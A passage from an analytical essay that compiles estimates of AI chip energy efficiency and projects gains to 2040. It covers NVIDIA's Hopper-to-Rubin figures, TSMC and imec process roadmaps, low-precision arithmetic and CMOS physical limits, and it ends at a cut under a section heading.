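Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) reports the slowest rate, with the efficiency of 43 machine learning accelerators doubling every 3.0 years (90 per cent range 2.7 to 3.3). The efficiency of a larger set of general graphics chips, released between 2006 and 2021, doubled every 2.7 years. Both trends are for operations on 32-bit numbers, the format with the longest record.

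Measuring performance at 32-bit precision lowers the estimate, because AI developers have largely moved to number formats with fewer bits and chip designers have followed them. NVIDIA's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, is about 15 times as fast at 16-bit arithmetic as at 32-bit, mostly because of circuits called tensor cores that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. At 32-bit precision, the H100 does about 0.09 trillion operations per joule, while NVIDIA's L40, a card built partly for graphics, does 0.30 trillion. A 32-bit comparison therefore makes the H100 look less than a third as efficient as the L40, even though few laboratories would choose the L40 over the H100 for training.

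Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) estimates that the energy efficiency of leading chips doubles about every two years, measured in 16-bit arithmetic on tensor cores. In this format, the H100 performs 1.4 trillion operations per joule, and MTIA, a chip Meta designed for its own data centres, performs 2.1 trillion.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) measured the efficiency of entire installations. It covered 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started up between 2019 and early 2025, and divided each system's 16-bit speed by all the power it needs, including networking and cooling. Efficiency rose by a factor of 1.34 a year, with a 90 per cent range of 1.25 to 1.43.

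Counting the power used by the whole system, not just the chips, gives a much lower efficiency. xAI's Colossus had 200,000 chips and needed about 300 MW, or 1,500 W per chip, although an H100 is rated at 700 W. That works out to about 0.67 trillion operations per joule, half the figure for the chip alone. The growth rate changes less. Almost all the gain came from installing newer chips, while cooling and power conversion improved efficiency by less than 5 per cent a year. Pilz and colleagues also assumed that the chips' share of power use stayed the same where owners did not report their power use.

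The three estimates are also closer than they look. Doubling every three years means growing 26 per cent a year, which is just inside the range Pilz and colleagues give, and 40 per cent is within that range too.

The starting year matters as well. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026) fits a trend to NVIDIA's data-centre chips from 2016 onwards and finds that the energy per 16-bit operation fell by 31 per cent a year, equivalent to a 45 per cent annual gain in efficiency. The individual chips show when this happened:

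| Chip | Year | 16-bit operations per joule | Gain per year since the previous chip listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 0.07 trillion | |
| A100 | 2020 | 0.78 trillion | 82% |
| B200 | 2024 | 2.3 trillion | 31% |

The A100 had tensor cores and the P100 did not, so the first four years include a one-time gain from adding them. The later rate of 31 per cent matches both the rate for supercomputers and Koomey and Naffziger's figure for ordinary computers after 2000.

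When the same paper measures each chip at the smallest number format it supports, energy per operation falls by 42 per cent a year, a 72 per cent annual gain in efficiency. Much of that extra gain comes from less precise arithmetic.

All the AI estimates use advertised speeds and power ratings, unlike Koomey's original data. Epoch AI notes that training runs typically achieve 20 to 70 per cent of a chip's peak speed, so the growth rates apply to real workloads only if that share stays roughly constant. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) reports a consistent rise over five generations of Google's chips. It also uses peak speed and rated power, though it cites a recommendation from within Google to use measurements from real workloads instead.

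### Blackwell and Rubin

NVIDIA has since followed Hopper, the H100's generation, with two more. Blackwell systems began selling in volume in late 2024, and the first test results for Rubin systems appeared in July 2026. gu-log's *NVIDIA's Compute Magic*, a second-hand account of a SemiAnalysis post, reports that 8-bit arithmetic per watt rose about 47 per cent from Hopper to Blackwell and nearly 83 per cent from Blackwell to Rubin.

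The chips' specifications bear this out. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin*, a SemiAnalysis report, list 10,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second for the Blackwell chip in NVIDIA's GB200 systems and 35,000 trillion for Rubin. Both chips do 8-bit arithmetic at half those speeds. Chu and colleagues give Blackwell's power as 1,000 to 1,400 W depending on the version, and the middle of that range reproduces both percentages:

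| Chip | 8-bit operations per second | Rated power | 8-bit operations per joule | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (Hopper) | 1,980 trillion | 700 W | 2.8 trillion | |
| GB200 (Blackwell) | 5,000 trillion | 1,200 W | 4.2 trillion | 47% |
| Rubin | 17,500 trillion | 2,300 W | 7.6 trillion | 83% |

The two steps multiply to a 2.7-fold gain. Over the four years from NVIDIA's launch of the H100 in 2022 to 2026, that is about 28 per cent a year, or a doubling every 2.8 years. The jump to Rubin is large for one generation, but the average is still close to the long-run trend.

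Speed rose much faster than efficiency. Rubin does 8.8 times as many 8-bit operations a second as the H100 but draws 3.3 times the power, so its performance per watt is only 2.7 times as high. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) finds the same pattern since the mid-2000s, with faster chips generally using more energy and costing more. Data centres can install bigger power supplies and liquid cooling, but phones can't, so only the 2.7-fold efficiency gain is relevant to them.

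Rubin's figures also depend heavily on the number format. NVIDIA doubled the width of the tensor cores for 4-bit and 8-bit arithmetic but not for 16-bit, where Rubin is only 1.6 times as fast as the GB200's chip. Because its rated power is 1.9 times as high, Rubin does about 17 per cent fewer 16-bit operations per joule at full rated power. The real drop is probably smaller, since a chip doing 16-bit work may not draw that much power. Progress up to 2026 therefore appears to have stopped when measured in 16-bit operations, but to be speeding up when measured in 8-bit operations.

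The gain also depends on the power setting. Rubin can run at 1,800 W instead of 2,300 W, and NVIDIA claims the same peak speed at both. If so, Rubin's 8-bit performance per watt at the lower setting would be 133 per cent higher than Blackwell's. Chu and colleagues report that the higher setting raises a rack's power by about 20 per cent but its performance by considerably less.

NVIDIA advertises an even higher speed for Rubin: 50,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, five times the GB200 figure. Rubin can reach that speed only if the data contain enough zeros to skip. Chu and colleagues say many engineers doubt that skipping zeros will work well and think the number may be pure marketing.

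### NVIDIA's millionfold claim

NVIDIA claims in *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt* that its chips' inference throughput per megawatt has improved a millionfold over six generations. That would average about sixteenfold for each of the five steps between generations, compared with the 1.5-fold and 1.8-fold steps in 8-bit arithmetic per watt.

Throughput per megawatt is the number of tokens a data centre produces each second, divided by the power it draws. It rises with any change that gets more tokens from the same electricity, including changes that don't make a chip's arithmetic more efficient.

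| Change | How it raises tokens per megawatt | Does it help a device with one user? |
|---|---|---|
| Lower precision (8 bits on Hopper, 4 on Blackwell) | Fewer bytes to read per weight and faster arithmetic | Yes, but local models commonly use 4 bits already |
| Larger batches | More users share each reading of the weights | No |
| Better software, including speculative decoding | More tokens from the same chips | Partly |
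| Racks of 72 linked chips instead of servers with 8 | Each chip holds fewer experts and serves more users with them | No |
| Less overhead for cooling and power conversion (25% of the equipment's power on Blackwell, 10% on Rubin) | About 14% more power for computing | No |
| More efficient chips and faster memory | More work per joule | Yes, if consumer chips improve as much |

NVIDIA's comparison of Rubin with Blackwell shows how much these choices matter. The company claims that Rubin delivers up to ten times Blackwell's throughput per megawatt. In July 2026 the cloud company CoreWeave also reported a tenfold gain, using a pre-production Rubin rack to run DeepSeek R1, a large open model from 2025. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) examined where the gain came from.

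CoreWeave's tenfold gain came from comparing Rubin with a Blackwell system running 2025 software, at a single speed of about 150 tokens a second per user. Ibarra and colleagues replaced the older Blackwell results with their own July 2026 measurements of GB300, the newer version of Blackwell. In that comparison, Rubin produced about twice as many tokens per megawatt as GB300 at speeds up to 100 tokens a second per user, and about four times as many at 200.

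Speed affects the comparison because serving each user faster requires smaller batches, which are less efficient. At 300 tokens a second, Rubin's advantage reached 5.4-fold, mainly because the GB300 could barely run that fast. At 350, the GB300 could not serve users at all, so no ratio can be calculated. At ordinary speeds, Rubin's advantage is about twofold, not far from the 83 per cent gain that the specifications imply.

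The gain also varies by AI model. NVIDIA reports that GB300 systems deliver up to 50 times Hopper's throughput per megawatt on DeepSeek R1. NVIDIA's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* reports up to 20 times on GLM-5.1 and 10 times on Kimi K2.6, and its *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* reports up to 15 times on DeepSeek V4 Pro. The 30x in that title is Rubin's advantage over Blackwell on long coding tasks. ServeTheHome's report from the Hot Chips 2026 conference says this advantage grows from 10 to 30 times as the speed per user rises.

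These measurements are a poor guide to how a laptop will perform in 2040, because much of the gain depends on having many users and many linked chips. They may all be accurate, and they matter to a company that sells tokens.

### Performance per dollar

Performance per dollar has lately risen faster than performance per watt. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49 per cent more performance each year from 2023 to 2025 (90 per cent range 36 to 66 per cent), a doubling every 1.7 years. The estimate multiplies each chip's speed by the number of bits in its number format, so doing twice as many operations at half the precision does not count as an improvement. There was almost no growth until mid-2024, then performance per dollar roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell. Adjusted for inflation, a GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as a P100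 did in 2016 but has about 200 times the performance, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much. Cheaper chips could let more people afford powerful desktops, but lower prices do not reduce the heat in a phone.

### What the rates would add up to by 2040

Small differences between annual rates become large over the 14 years from 2026 to 2040:

| Record | Gain per year | Doubling time | Gain over 14 years |
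|---|---|---|---|
| All computers, 1946 to 2009 | 56% | 1.57 years | about 480-fold |
| Leading AI chips, 16-bit | 40% | 2.1 years | 111-fold |
| Whole AI supercomputers, 16-bit | 34% | 2.4 years | 60-fold |
| Computers after 2000 | 31% | 2.6 years | 42-fold |
| General graphics chips, 32-bit | 29% | 2.7 years | 36-fold |
| H100 to Rubin, 8-bit | 28% | 2.8 years | 32-fold |
| Machine-learning GPUs, 32-bit | 26% | 3.0 years | 25-fold |

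The first row is only for comparison, because that pace ended 25 years ago. The 111-fold gain also looks too high for a central estimate. It would require performance per watt to grow 40 per cent a year until 2040, while NVIDIA's chips have gained about 30 per cent a year in a fixed number format since 2020. The 25-fold gain is probably a little low, since it is based on a format that AI chip designers no longer prioritise.

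If the trend continues, the most reasonable range for the gain is 30- to 60-fold, and the best single guess is about 40-fold. The statistical uncertainty alone is wider than that, because the range Pilz and colleagues give for the annual rate would compound to a gain of 23- to 150-fold.

These records also cover data-centre chips and ordinary computers, not phones, and they measure arithmetic, which has improved faster than memory. If phone chips kept pace, a 40-fold gain by 2040 would let a phone running at 4 W do as much arithmetic as the same kind of chip does today at 160 W.

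## Where did the gains come from, and can they be repeated?

A 40-fold gain by 2040 would require engineers to keep finding ways to save energy about as fast as they have since 2000. Most past savings have come from smaller transistors, fewer bits per number and circuits specialised for one kind of arithmetic. Running chips more slowly also saves energy, though data centres have made little use of this.

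### Smaller transistors

A chip computes by switching transistors on and off, and each switch charges or discharges a tiny amount of silicon and wire. The energy for one on-off cycle is roughly:

- energy = capacitance × voltage²

Capacitance, the charge that the transistor and its wires hold per volt, falls as they get smaller. Switching energy is proportional to the square of the voltage, so halving the voltage cuts the energy to a quarter.

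In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when engineers shrink a transistor's dimensions and its voltage by the same proportion. Each new generation usually shrank both by 30 per cent. Capacitance also falls by 30 per cent, so the switching energy falls to 0.7 × 0.7², or about a third, of its old value. The transistor switches 40 per cent faster and takes up half the area. Even at that speed it draws half the power, so a chip can hold twice as many transistors without getting hotter. This pattern, called Dennard scaling, explains much of the rapid progress in Koomey's record before 2000.

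*The Incredible Shrinking Transistor* gives the supply voltage as 5 V in the early 1990s and 1.2 V around 2005. By the formula, that drop alone cut switching energy 17-fold. Leakage then nearly stopped the voltage from falling further. A transistor switches quickly only if the supply is well above the threshold voltage at which it turns on. To keep lowering the supply, engineers had to lower the threshold too, but a transistor with a low threshold never turns fully off. Its leakage current grows roughly tenfold for each tenth of a volt taken off the threshold. Supply voltages are now typically around 0.7 V, so the reductions since 2005 have cut switching energy only threefold.

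New manufacturing processes still save energy, mostly by reducing capacitance. TSMC, which makes the most advanced chips for Apple, NVIDIA and AMD, publishes how much power it expects each process to save at a fixed speed. Process names, such as N2 for "2 nanometres" and A14 for "14 angstroms", no longer match any physical dimension. The table combines figures from TSMC (2026), Semiconductor Digest and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026).

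| Process | Compared with | Power saved at the same speed | Gain in performance per watt | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | N3E | 24 to 35% | 1.3 to 1.5 times | 2025 |
| A16 (for data centres) | N2P | 15 to 20% | about 1.2 times | 2026 or 2027 |
| N2U | N2P | 8 to 10% | 1.1 times | 2028 |
| A14 | N2 | 25 to 30% | 1.3 to 1.4 times | 2028 |
| A13 | A14 | not published (6% less area) | | 2029 |
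| A12 (for data centres) | A16 | not published | | 2029 |

N2 cuts power use by 35 per cent at higher voltages but by only 24 per cent at the lower voltages a phone needs under sustained load.

A14 is TSMC's next full process generation for phones and laptops. TSMC (2025) first promised "up to" 30 per cent less power than N2, and its latest conference paper gives 25 to 30 per cent (IT之家, *台积电将于IEDM2026首次公开A14工艺细节*, 2026). Shilov (2026) reports in *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design* that the saving is 23 per cent against N2P, a refined version of N2. TSMC expects volume production in the second half of 2028 (快科技, *台积电1.4nm制程取得重大进展！客户可以开始设计芯片了*, 2026), about three years after N2.

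A gain of 1.33 to 1.43 times in three years is 10 to 13 per cent a year. At that pace, better manufacturing processes would make chips only four to five times as efficient by 2040. For a 40-fold gain, chip design would have to improve efficiency by a further factor of eight to ten.

The Belgian research centre imec, which develops processes with TSMC, Intel and Samsung, has a roadmap that runs further. Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* gives its dimensions. Multiplying the gate pitch, which is the distance between neighbouring transistor gates, by the height of a standard circuit cell gives a rough measure of the area that logic takes up.

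| Process | Expected | Gate pitch | Cell height | Area compared with N2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | now | 48 nm | 132 nm | 100% |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 nm | 115 nm | 82% |
| A10 | 2030 to 2031 | 42 nm | 98 nm | 65% |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 nm | 80 nm | 53% |
| A5 | 2035 to 2036 | 42 nm | 64 nm | 42% |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 nm | 50 nm | 31% |

The gate pitch hardly changes after 2030. From the A7 node onwards, most of the shrinkage comes from a design called CFET, which stacks the two kinds of transistor that a logic circuit needs on top of each other.

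Denser logic does not necessarily use less energy. Imec's *Advancing the development of monolithic CFETs* reports simulations of a simple test circuit with stacked transistors, in which each process from A7 to A3 needs extra design changes just to maintain speed while limiting the rise in power per unit of area. If speed stays the same and power per unit of area does not fall, energy per switch can fall no faster than area. That would limit the efficiency gain from N2 to A3 to at most 3.2-fold by 2038, slightly less than TSMC's recent pace would give.

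These dates also tend to slip. Imec's roadmap once put the A2 process in 2036, according to Bits&Chips. A later version moved it to 2039 (PC Gamer, *New chip industry roadmap*), and the May 2026 version moved it to around 2041 (*Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation*, 2026). Progress has slowed, but Hiramoto and Wakabayashi (2024) reviewed roadmap forecasts for speed and energy in *Future Perspectives of CMOS Logic Innovation Beyond 2nm* and concluded that progress will not stop soon.

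### Fewer bits per number

A binary multiplier works like long multiplication on paper, multiplying every digit of one number by every digit of the other. Two 8-bit numbers need 64 of these small products, and two 32-bit numbers need 1,024. Using a quarter of the bits therefore takes about a sixteenth of the work. Measured energy falls by nearly the same factor. In *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023), Bill Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, lists 3.1 picojoules for a 32-bit integer multiplication and 0.2 for an 8-bit one, on an old 45 nm process.

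The saving is smaller for floating-point numbers, because the multiplier handles only their significant bits. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant bits and a 16-bit one has 11. By Dally's figures, multiplying two 32-bit numbers takes 3.7 picojoules and multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes 1.1. The saving is also smaller for addition and data movement, because their energy use falls roughly in proportion to the number of bits.

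NVIDIA's AI chips used 32-bit numbers in 2012. The company added faster 16-bit arithmetic in 2016, 8-bit integer matrix arithmetic in 2018, 8-bit floating point with the H100 in 2022 and 4-bit floating point with Blackwell in 2024. Each step depended on finding that neural networks tolerate the coarser rounding.

The number of bits per weight can be halved only twice more, from 4 to 2 and from 2 to 1. At about 1.6 bits, a weight can only be minus one, zero or one. Multiplying by such a weight means subtracting, skipping or adding, so the chip no longer needs a multiplier.

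Those last steps also save less than the earlier ones. By the square rule, a 4-bit multiplication uses about 0.05 picojoules on Dally's scale, and adding the result to a 16-bit running total uses another 0.05. Going from 4 bits to 2 would cut the combined energy from 0.10 to about 0.06 picojoules, and going to 1 bit would cut it to about 0.05. So even if a model still worked with such coarse rounding, the arithmetic would become at most twice as efficient.

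Dally also describes ways to get more accuracy from the same number of bits. Numbers spaced logarithmically have a worst-case rounding error of 9 per cent at 4 bits, compared with 33 per cent for integers. Giving each small group of numbers its own scaling factor, as MXFP4 does, also improves accuracy, and it added only 0.8 per cent to the energy use of a test chip. These methods make 4-bit arithmetic usable for more of a model, but they do not allow another long series of halvings.

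Home computers may have slightly more to gain than data centres from low-precision arithmetic. Many local AI programs store weights at 4 bits but expand them to 16 bits before multiplying, which saves memory but little computation.

### Matrix units

A general-purpose processor spends most of its energy organising the work. It has to fetch each instruction from memory, decode it, find the numbers and send them to the right circuit. Dally cites an ARM phone processor that uses about 250 picojoules on an instruction to add two 16-bit numbers, of which the addition itself takes 0.032 picojoules.

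Graphics chips have simpler control circuits, but the overhead is still about 30 picojoules per instruction. NVIDIA reduced its share by making each instruction do more:

| What one instruction does | Overhead, compared with the energy of the arithmetic |
|---|---|
| One 16-bit multiplication and addition | 2,000% |
| A sum of four products | 500% |
| A small 16-bit matrix multiplication | 22% |
| A small 8-bit matrix multiplication | 16% |

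The last two instructions run on tensor cores, NVIDIA's name for its matrix units. The first tensor cores multiplied four-by-four blocks of numbers, which takes 64 multiply-add operations, so one fetch and decode served all 64. This suits language models well because nearly all their work is matrix multiplication.

A chip with 2,000 per cent overhead uses 21 units of energy for each unit of useful arithmetic, while one with 16 per cent overhead uses 1.16. That is an 18-fold improvement in energy efficiency, and removing the remaining overhead would add only another 16 per cent. Some consumer chips got matrix units late, though. Apple added them to its laptop graphics processors only in 2025, with the M5.

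### Dally's thousandfold

In his talk at the Hot Chips conference in August 2023, Dally broke down how NVIDIA's fastest single chip became a thousand times faster at AI inference in ten years, from 3.9 trillion operations a second on the K20X in 2012 to 4,000 trillion on the H100.

| Source | Gain | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Number formats, from 32 bits to 8 | 16-fold | Less than twofold beyond the 4 bits already in use |
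| Complex instructions, mainly for matrices | 12.5-fold | At most 1.16-fold |
| Manufacturing process, from 28 nm to 5 nm | 2.5-fold | Four- to fivefold by 2040 at TSMC's recent pace |
| Skipping zeros | twofold | Uncertain |

Dally said that number formats had brought the biggest gain, according to an IEEE Spectrum article carried by StatNano (2023). Improvements in the manufacturing process contributed only a 2.5-fold gain over a decade, which is just under 10 per cent a year and about what TSMC now promises for A14. Efficiency gains from smaller transistors were therefore already slow, and they have not slowed much further recently. One-time changes in chip design supplied the rest of the improvement.

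Epoch AI found a similar pattern across more than 100 AI chips from several companies. Raw operations per second grew about 20 per cent a year, with further gains from tensor cores and shorter number formats.

The thousandfold figure measures speed, so it overstates the gain in efficiency. The K20X drew 235 W and the H100 draws 700 W, so performance per watt rose about 340-fold. Without the factor for skipping zeros, which few models can use, the gain is about 170-fold, or 67 per cent a year. That is still twice the long-run rate for a fixed number format, but it came mainly from changes in number formats and from matrix units, which offer little room for further gains.

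### Lower voltages and slower clocks

Transistors switch faster at higher voltages, so a designer who accepts a slower clock can lower the voltage and use less energy per operation.

TSMC says that, compared with N2, a chip made on A14 can run up to 15 per cent faster at the same power, or use up to 30 per cent less power at the same speed. Both options use the same transistors at different settings, so there is a trade-off between speed and energy efficiency. Switching from the fast setting to the efficient one makes the chip 13 per cent slower and cuts its power by 30 per cent, so each operation takes about 20 per cent less energy.

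Much larger savings are possible at very low voltages. Dally describes a small NVIDIA test chip for 4-bit arithmetic that runs at anything from 0.46 to 1.05 V. Its clock is nearly 12 times slower at the lowest voltage than at the highest, but by the switching formula each operation takes only a fifth of the energy. At 0.46 V, the chip does 95.6 trillion operations per joule, compared with about 15 trillion at 4 bits for Rubin, which uses a newer process. This comparison overstates the test chip's advantage because its figure excludes main memory and assumes that half the input numbers are zero.

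A slow chip can compensate by running more circuits at once, and a language model's work divides easily among them, but this takes more silicon. At the test chip's efficiency, reading a 10,000-token prompt with GLM-5.2 would use about 8.4 joules, which a phone could supply in about two seconds at 4 W. To finish that quickly, the phone would need roughly 190 square millimetres of these circuits, and an entire high-end phone chip measures only about 100. A practical design would use fewer circuits at a somewhat higher voltage and take longer.

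Generating an answer takes so little arithmetic that chip area is not an obstacle. At the same efficiency, the arithmetic for one GLM-5.2 token would use less than a thousandth of a joule. A phone can use 0.4 joules per token, so almost all of that energy would be available for moving data.

Transistors designed for low voltages make this approach more practical. Lammers reports that N2 works particularly well below 0.6 V, where it gains an extra 20 per cent in speed. But transistors leak current for longer during a slower operation, so below a certain voltage the total energy per operation starts to rise again. Phone chips already use fairly low voltages under sustained load. Going from 0.7 V to 0.5 V would halve their switching energy, so a further twofold gain is a reasonable estimate.

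### Why the gains might continue

Adding up the known sources of savings has been a bad way to predict chip progress. An engineer who tried it in 2012 would probably have left out tensor cores, which arrived in 2017 and gave one of the largest gains of the decade. NVIDIA's *Heeding Huang's Law* reports Dally's view that each new processor requires new inventions, whereas a generation ago engineers could mostly rely on smaller transistors. If he is right, it is normal for the list of known remaining savings to be short.

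Recent chips give this argument some support. From the H100 to Rubin, 8-bit performance per watt rose 2.7-fold, even though both chips have tensor cores and the number format is the same. TSMC's figures for the two chips' manufacturing processes suggest that smaller transistors account for a factor of about 1.5. The remaining factor of 1.8, gained over four years, must have come from design.

Packaging is probably the best prospect for further gains. Moving data between separate chips uses far more energy than moving it within one, so engineers are putting chips closer together or stacking them. *Technical Articles*, from the packaging team of the IEEE's International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, reports that a new manufacturing process now improves performance by less than 30 per cent. Dense packaging has doubled performance and cut the energy for transfers between chips by 75 per cent.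 TSMC plans to stack A14 chips on one another from 2029, with 1.8 times as many connections per unit of area as stacked N2 chips. Imec's roadmap also places more memory next to the logic during the 2030s.

A lot of money and effort is also going into this work. AI companies buy enough chips to pay for manufacturing processes that phone makers could not fund alone. Google already uses an AI system, AlphaChip, to arrange the circuits on its TPUs, and better AI could let designers try far more ideas. Kaarsberg (2024) describes a US government programme, EES2, that aims to make microelectronics a thousand times more efficient over two decades. This is a target, not a forecast, and meeting it would require efficiency to double every two years, which is close to the fastest estimates for AI chips.

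### Why they might slow down

The largest past gains can't happen again. Designers can move from 32-bit to 4-bit arithmetic only once, and they have already removed most of the instruction overhead. If better processes improve efficiency four- to fivefold by 2040, lower voltages twofold, and shorter numbers somewhat less than twofold, the combined gain is about 15- to 20-fold. That is at most half the 40-fold gain the historical trend implies, even though it includes a gain from shorter numbers that the trend mostly leaves out.

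The newest methods also favour data centres. TSMC now develops separate processes for them, A16 and A12, which deliver power through the back of the chip and cost more. Its large multi-chip packages and optical links are no use in a phone. Stacking could help small devices, but it concentrates heat.

AI-assisted design can't do much to improve manufacturing before the early 2030s. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in July that developing a new process and bringing it to high-volume production takes five to seven years, according to TrendForce's *TSMC A14 Validation Nears 90% of Target* (2026). Any process in large-scale use by 2031 is therefore already in development.

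### What to expect by 2031

If design gains continue, performance per watt at a fixed number format should keep growing about 30 per cent a year, reaching 3.7 times its present level by 2031. A leading data-centre chip would then do about 56 trillion 4-bit operations per joule, compared with Rubin's 15 trillion. If design gains largely stop, better manufacturing processes would still raise performance per watt to 1.6 to 1.8 times its present level, and small design improvements might bring it to twice that level, or about 30 trillion operations per joule.

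A threefold gain over five years seems most likely. Manufacturing's contribution over that period is fairly predictable, and the progress from the H100 to Rubin is good evidence that designers still have ideas for improvement, though they may not keep up that pace. If efficiency tripled every five years, the gain would compound to about 22-fold by 2040, somewhat below the 30- to 60-fold range from the historical record.

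## How close are present chips to the physical limits?

Performance per watt can rise 20- to 60-fold by 2040 only if physical limits allow it. Present chips use thousands of times the minimum energy that physics requires for computing. But the ordinary digital chips in phones and computers can't approach that minimum, and their own limit is much closer to present energy use.

### The minimum energy for a bit

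In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out that erasing a bit must release heat. Before the erasure the bit could be 0 or 1, and afterwards it is 0 either way, so the chip has lost the record of which it was. By the second law of thermodynamics, that lost information has to reappear as disorder in the surroundings, which means heat. The minimum is:

- energy per erased bit = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per degree), T is the temperature above absolute zero and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature this comes to 2.9 × 10^-21 joules, or 0.0029 attojoules (an attojoule, aJ, is 10^-18 joules), so one joule could erase about 3.5 × 10^20 bits. Ordinary logic routinely erases bits. For example, an AND gate turns two bits into one, and an output of 0 could have come from any of three input combinations.

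A transistor that ran at Landauer's minimum would be useless, because random thermal motion would keep flipping it. In the usual simple model, an energy barrier holds each bit in place, and the chance that heat carries the bit over a barrier of height E is about e^(−E/kT). For a barrier at Landauer's minimum, kT ln 2, that chance is one in two.

A processor needs a far lower chance of error per switch. NVIDIA's H100 has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 billion cycles a second. If a tenth of the transistors switch in each cycle, the chip performs about 1.5 × 10^19 switches a second. Barriers of 40 kT would allow about 60 errors a second, while barriers of 60 kT would allow one every three months. Reliable switching therefore takes roughly 10 to 100 times Landauer's minimum, or slightly more with a safety margin.

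*Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues, 2026) puts the minimum energy for reliable logic at about 100 kT, or 0.4 attojoules (aJ), per switch. In its simulations, the best present transistors use 30 to 50 aJ, which is more than 10,000 times Landauer's minimum but only about 100 times the minimum for reliable logic.

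Neural networks tolerate occasional errors, so an AI chip could in principle run below 0.4 aJ. *Beating the Landauer's limit by trading energy with uncertainty* (2011) explores how a switch can release less heat if its result is allowed to be less certain.

### From one switch to one operation

A single arithmetic operation uses energy to switch transistors many times and to charge the wires between them. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) added up the energy for both to estimate how efficient a chip could ever become using CMOS, the transistor technology in almost all present digital chips. The estimate excludes analogue chips and reversible ones, which avoid erasing bits.

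Ho and colleagues also checked whether leakage could set the limit. With an older figure of 10 nanoamps per transistor, an H100's transistors would leak 520 W, most of the chip's 700 W rating. But modern fin-shaped transistors leak so much less that the total would be about 0.01 W, so the final model leaves leakage out. It has two parts:

- transistor energy per operation = energy per switch × switches per operation
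- wire energy per operation = capacitance per metre × average wire length × number of wires × voltage²

Ho and colleagues gave each quantity a range for the best chip that engineers could build:

| Quantity | Now | Range for the best possible chip |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 30 to 50 aJ | 0.03 to 1 aJ |
| Switches per 4-bit operation | about 900 (H100, scaled to 4 bits) | 30 to 3,000 |
| Wire capacitance | 2 picofarads per cm | 0.2 to 2 picofarads per cm |
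| Average wire length per transistor | about 240 nm | 12.5 to 190 nm |
| Supply voltage | about 0.7 V | 0.1 to 0.6 V |

The range for energy per switch comes from earlier studies of the minimum energy for ordinary, irreversible switching. Ho and colleagues give Landauer's minimum as 4 × 10^-21 joules, which is kT rather than kT ln 2, but the error hardly matters because the final range is so wide.

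The estimate of the number of switches starts from an efficient 4-bit multiplier, which needs about 300 transistors. The lower figure of 30 assumes that about a tenth of them switch in each cycle, as in a typical circuit. The upper figure of 3,000 assumes that all 300 switch and that control circuits multiply the total by ten. This overhead seems realistic given the H100, which has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it does in a cycle. A bare 16-bit multiplier would need about 4,800, so even if only a third of the chip serves 16-bit arithmetic, the H100 uses about ten times the minimum.

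Ho and colleagues assumed one charged wire per switch, so the number of wires has the same range as the number of switches. They took the average wire to be five times as long as the gate pitch, which is now about 48 nm. A 2022 industry roadmap projects a gate pitch of 38 nm by 2037. The upper estimate of wire length uses that figure, and the lower estimate uses an extreme pitch of 2.5 nm.

The minimum voltage is less certain. In theory a transistor can switch at 0.036 V, but leakage makes such a low voltage wasteful, and studies of real circuits found that they are most efficient near 0.2 V. According to another analysis, practical chips need at least 0.5 V, with 0.2 V to control leakage and 0.3 V to drive enough current.

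Ho and colleagues then ran a simulation that picked a random value from each range, added the transistor and wire energies, and repeated this many times. It sampled evenly on a logarithmic scale, so a value between 30 and 300 switches was as likely as one between 300 and 3,000. They also let some quantities rise and fall together, since voltage and wire length, for example, may be related. They call this step ad hoc, but leaving it out would have made the result look more certain than it is.

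The results averaged 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule on a logarithmic scale. To compare them with the H100, Ho and colleagues assumed that a 16-bit operation takes 16 times the energy of a 4-bit one. This gives a limit of 2.9 × 10^14 sixteen-bit operations per joule, about 207 times the H100's 1.4 × 10^12. The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five, so the likely range is about 40 to 1,000 times the H100's efficiency.

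### The conversion between number formats

The 207-fold figure depends on the assumption that energy grows with the square of the number of bits. That holds for simple multipliers but not for a whole chip. NVIDIA lists Rubin at 4,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its 35,000 trillion at 4 bits is only 8.75 times as fast, not 16 times. The distance to the limit therefore changes with the format:

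| Format | H100, operations per joule | Rubin at 2,300 W | Estimated limit | Gain left after Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1.4 trillion | 1.7 trillion | 290 trillion | about 170-fold |
| 8-bit | 2.8 trillion | 7.6 trillion | 1,200 trillion | about 155-fold |
| 4-bit | no 4-bit circuits | 15 trillion | 4,700 trillion | about 310-fold |

The 207-fold figure is for 16-bit arithmetic and the 2.7-fold gain from the H100 to Rubin is for 8-bit, so dividing one by the other to get a remaining gain of 77-fold would mix formats. Local models already use 4-bit weights, so the 310-fold figure may be the most relevant to them if their arithmetic also moves to 4 bits. The 8-bit figure of 155-fold is a more cautious basis for estimating dates.

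### Voltages and wires

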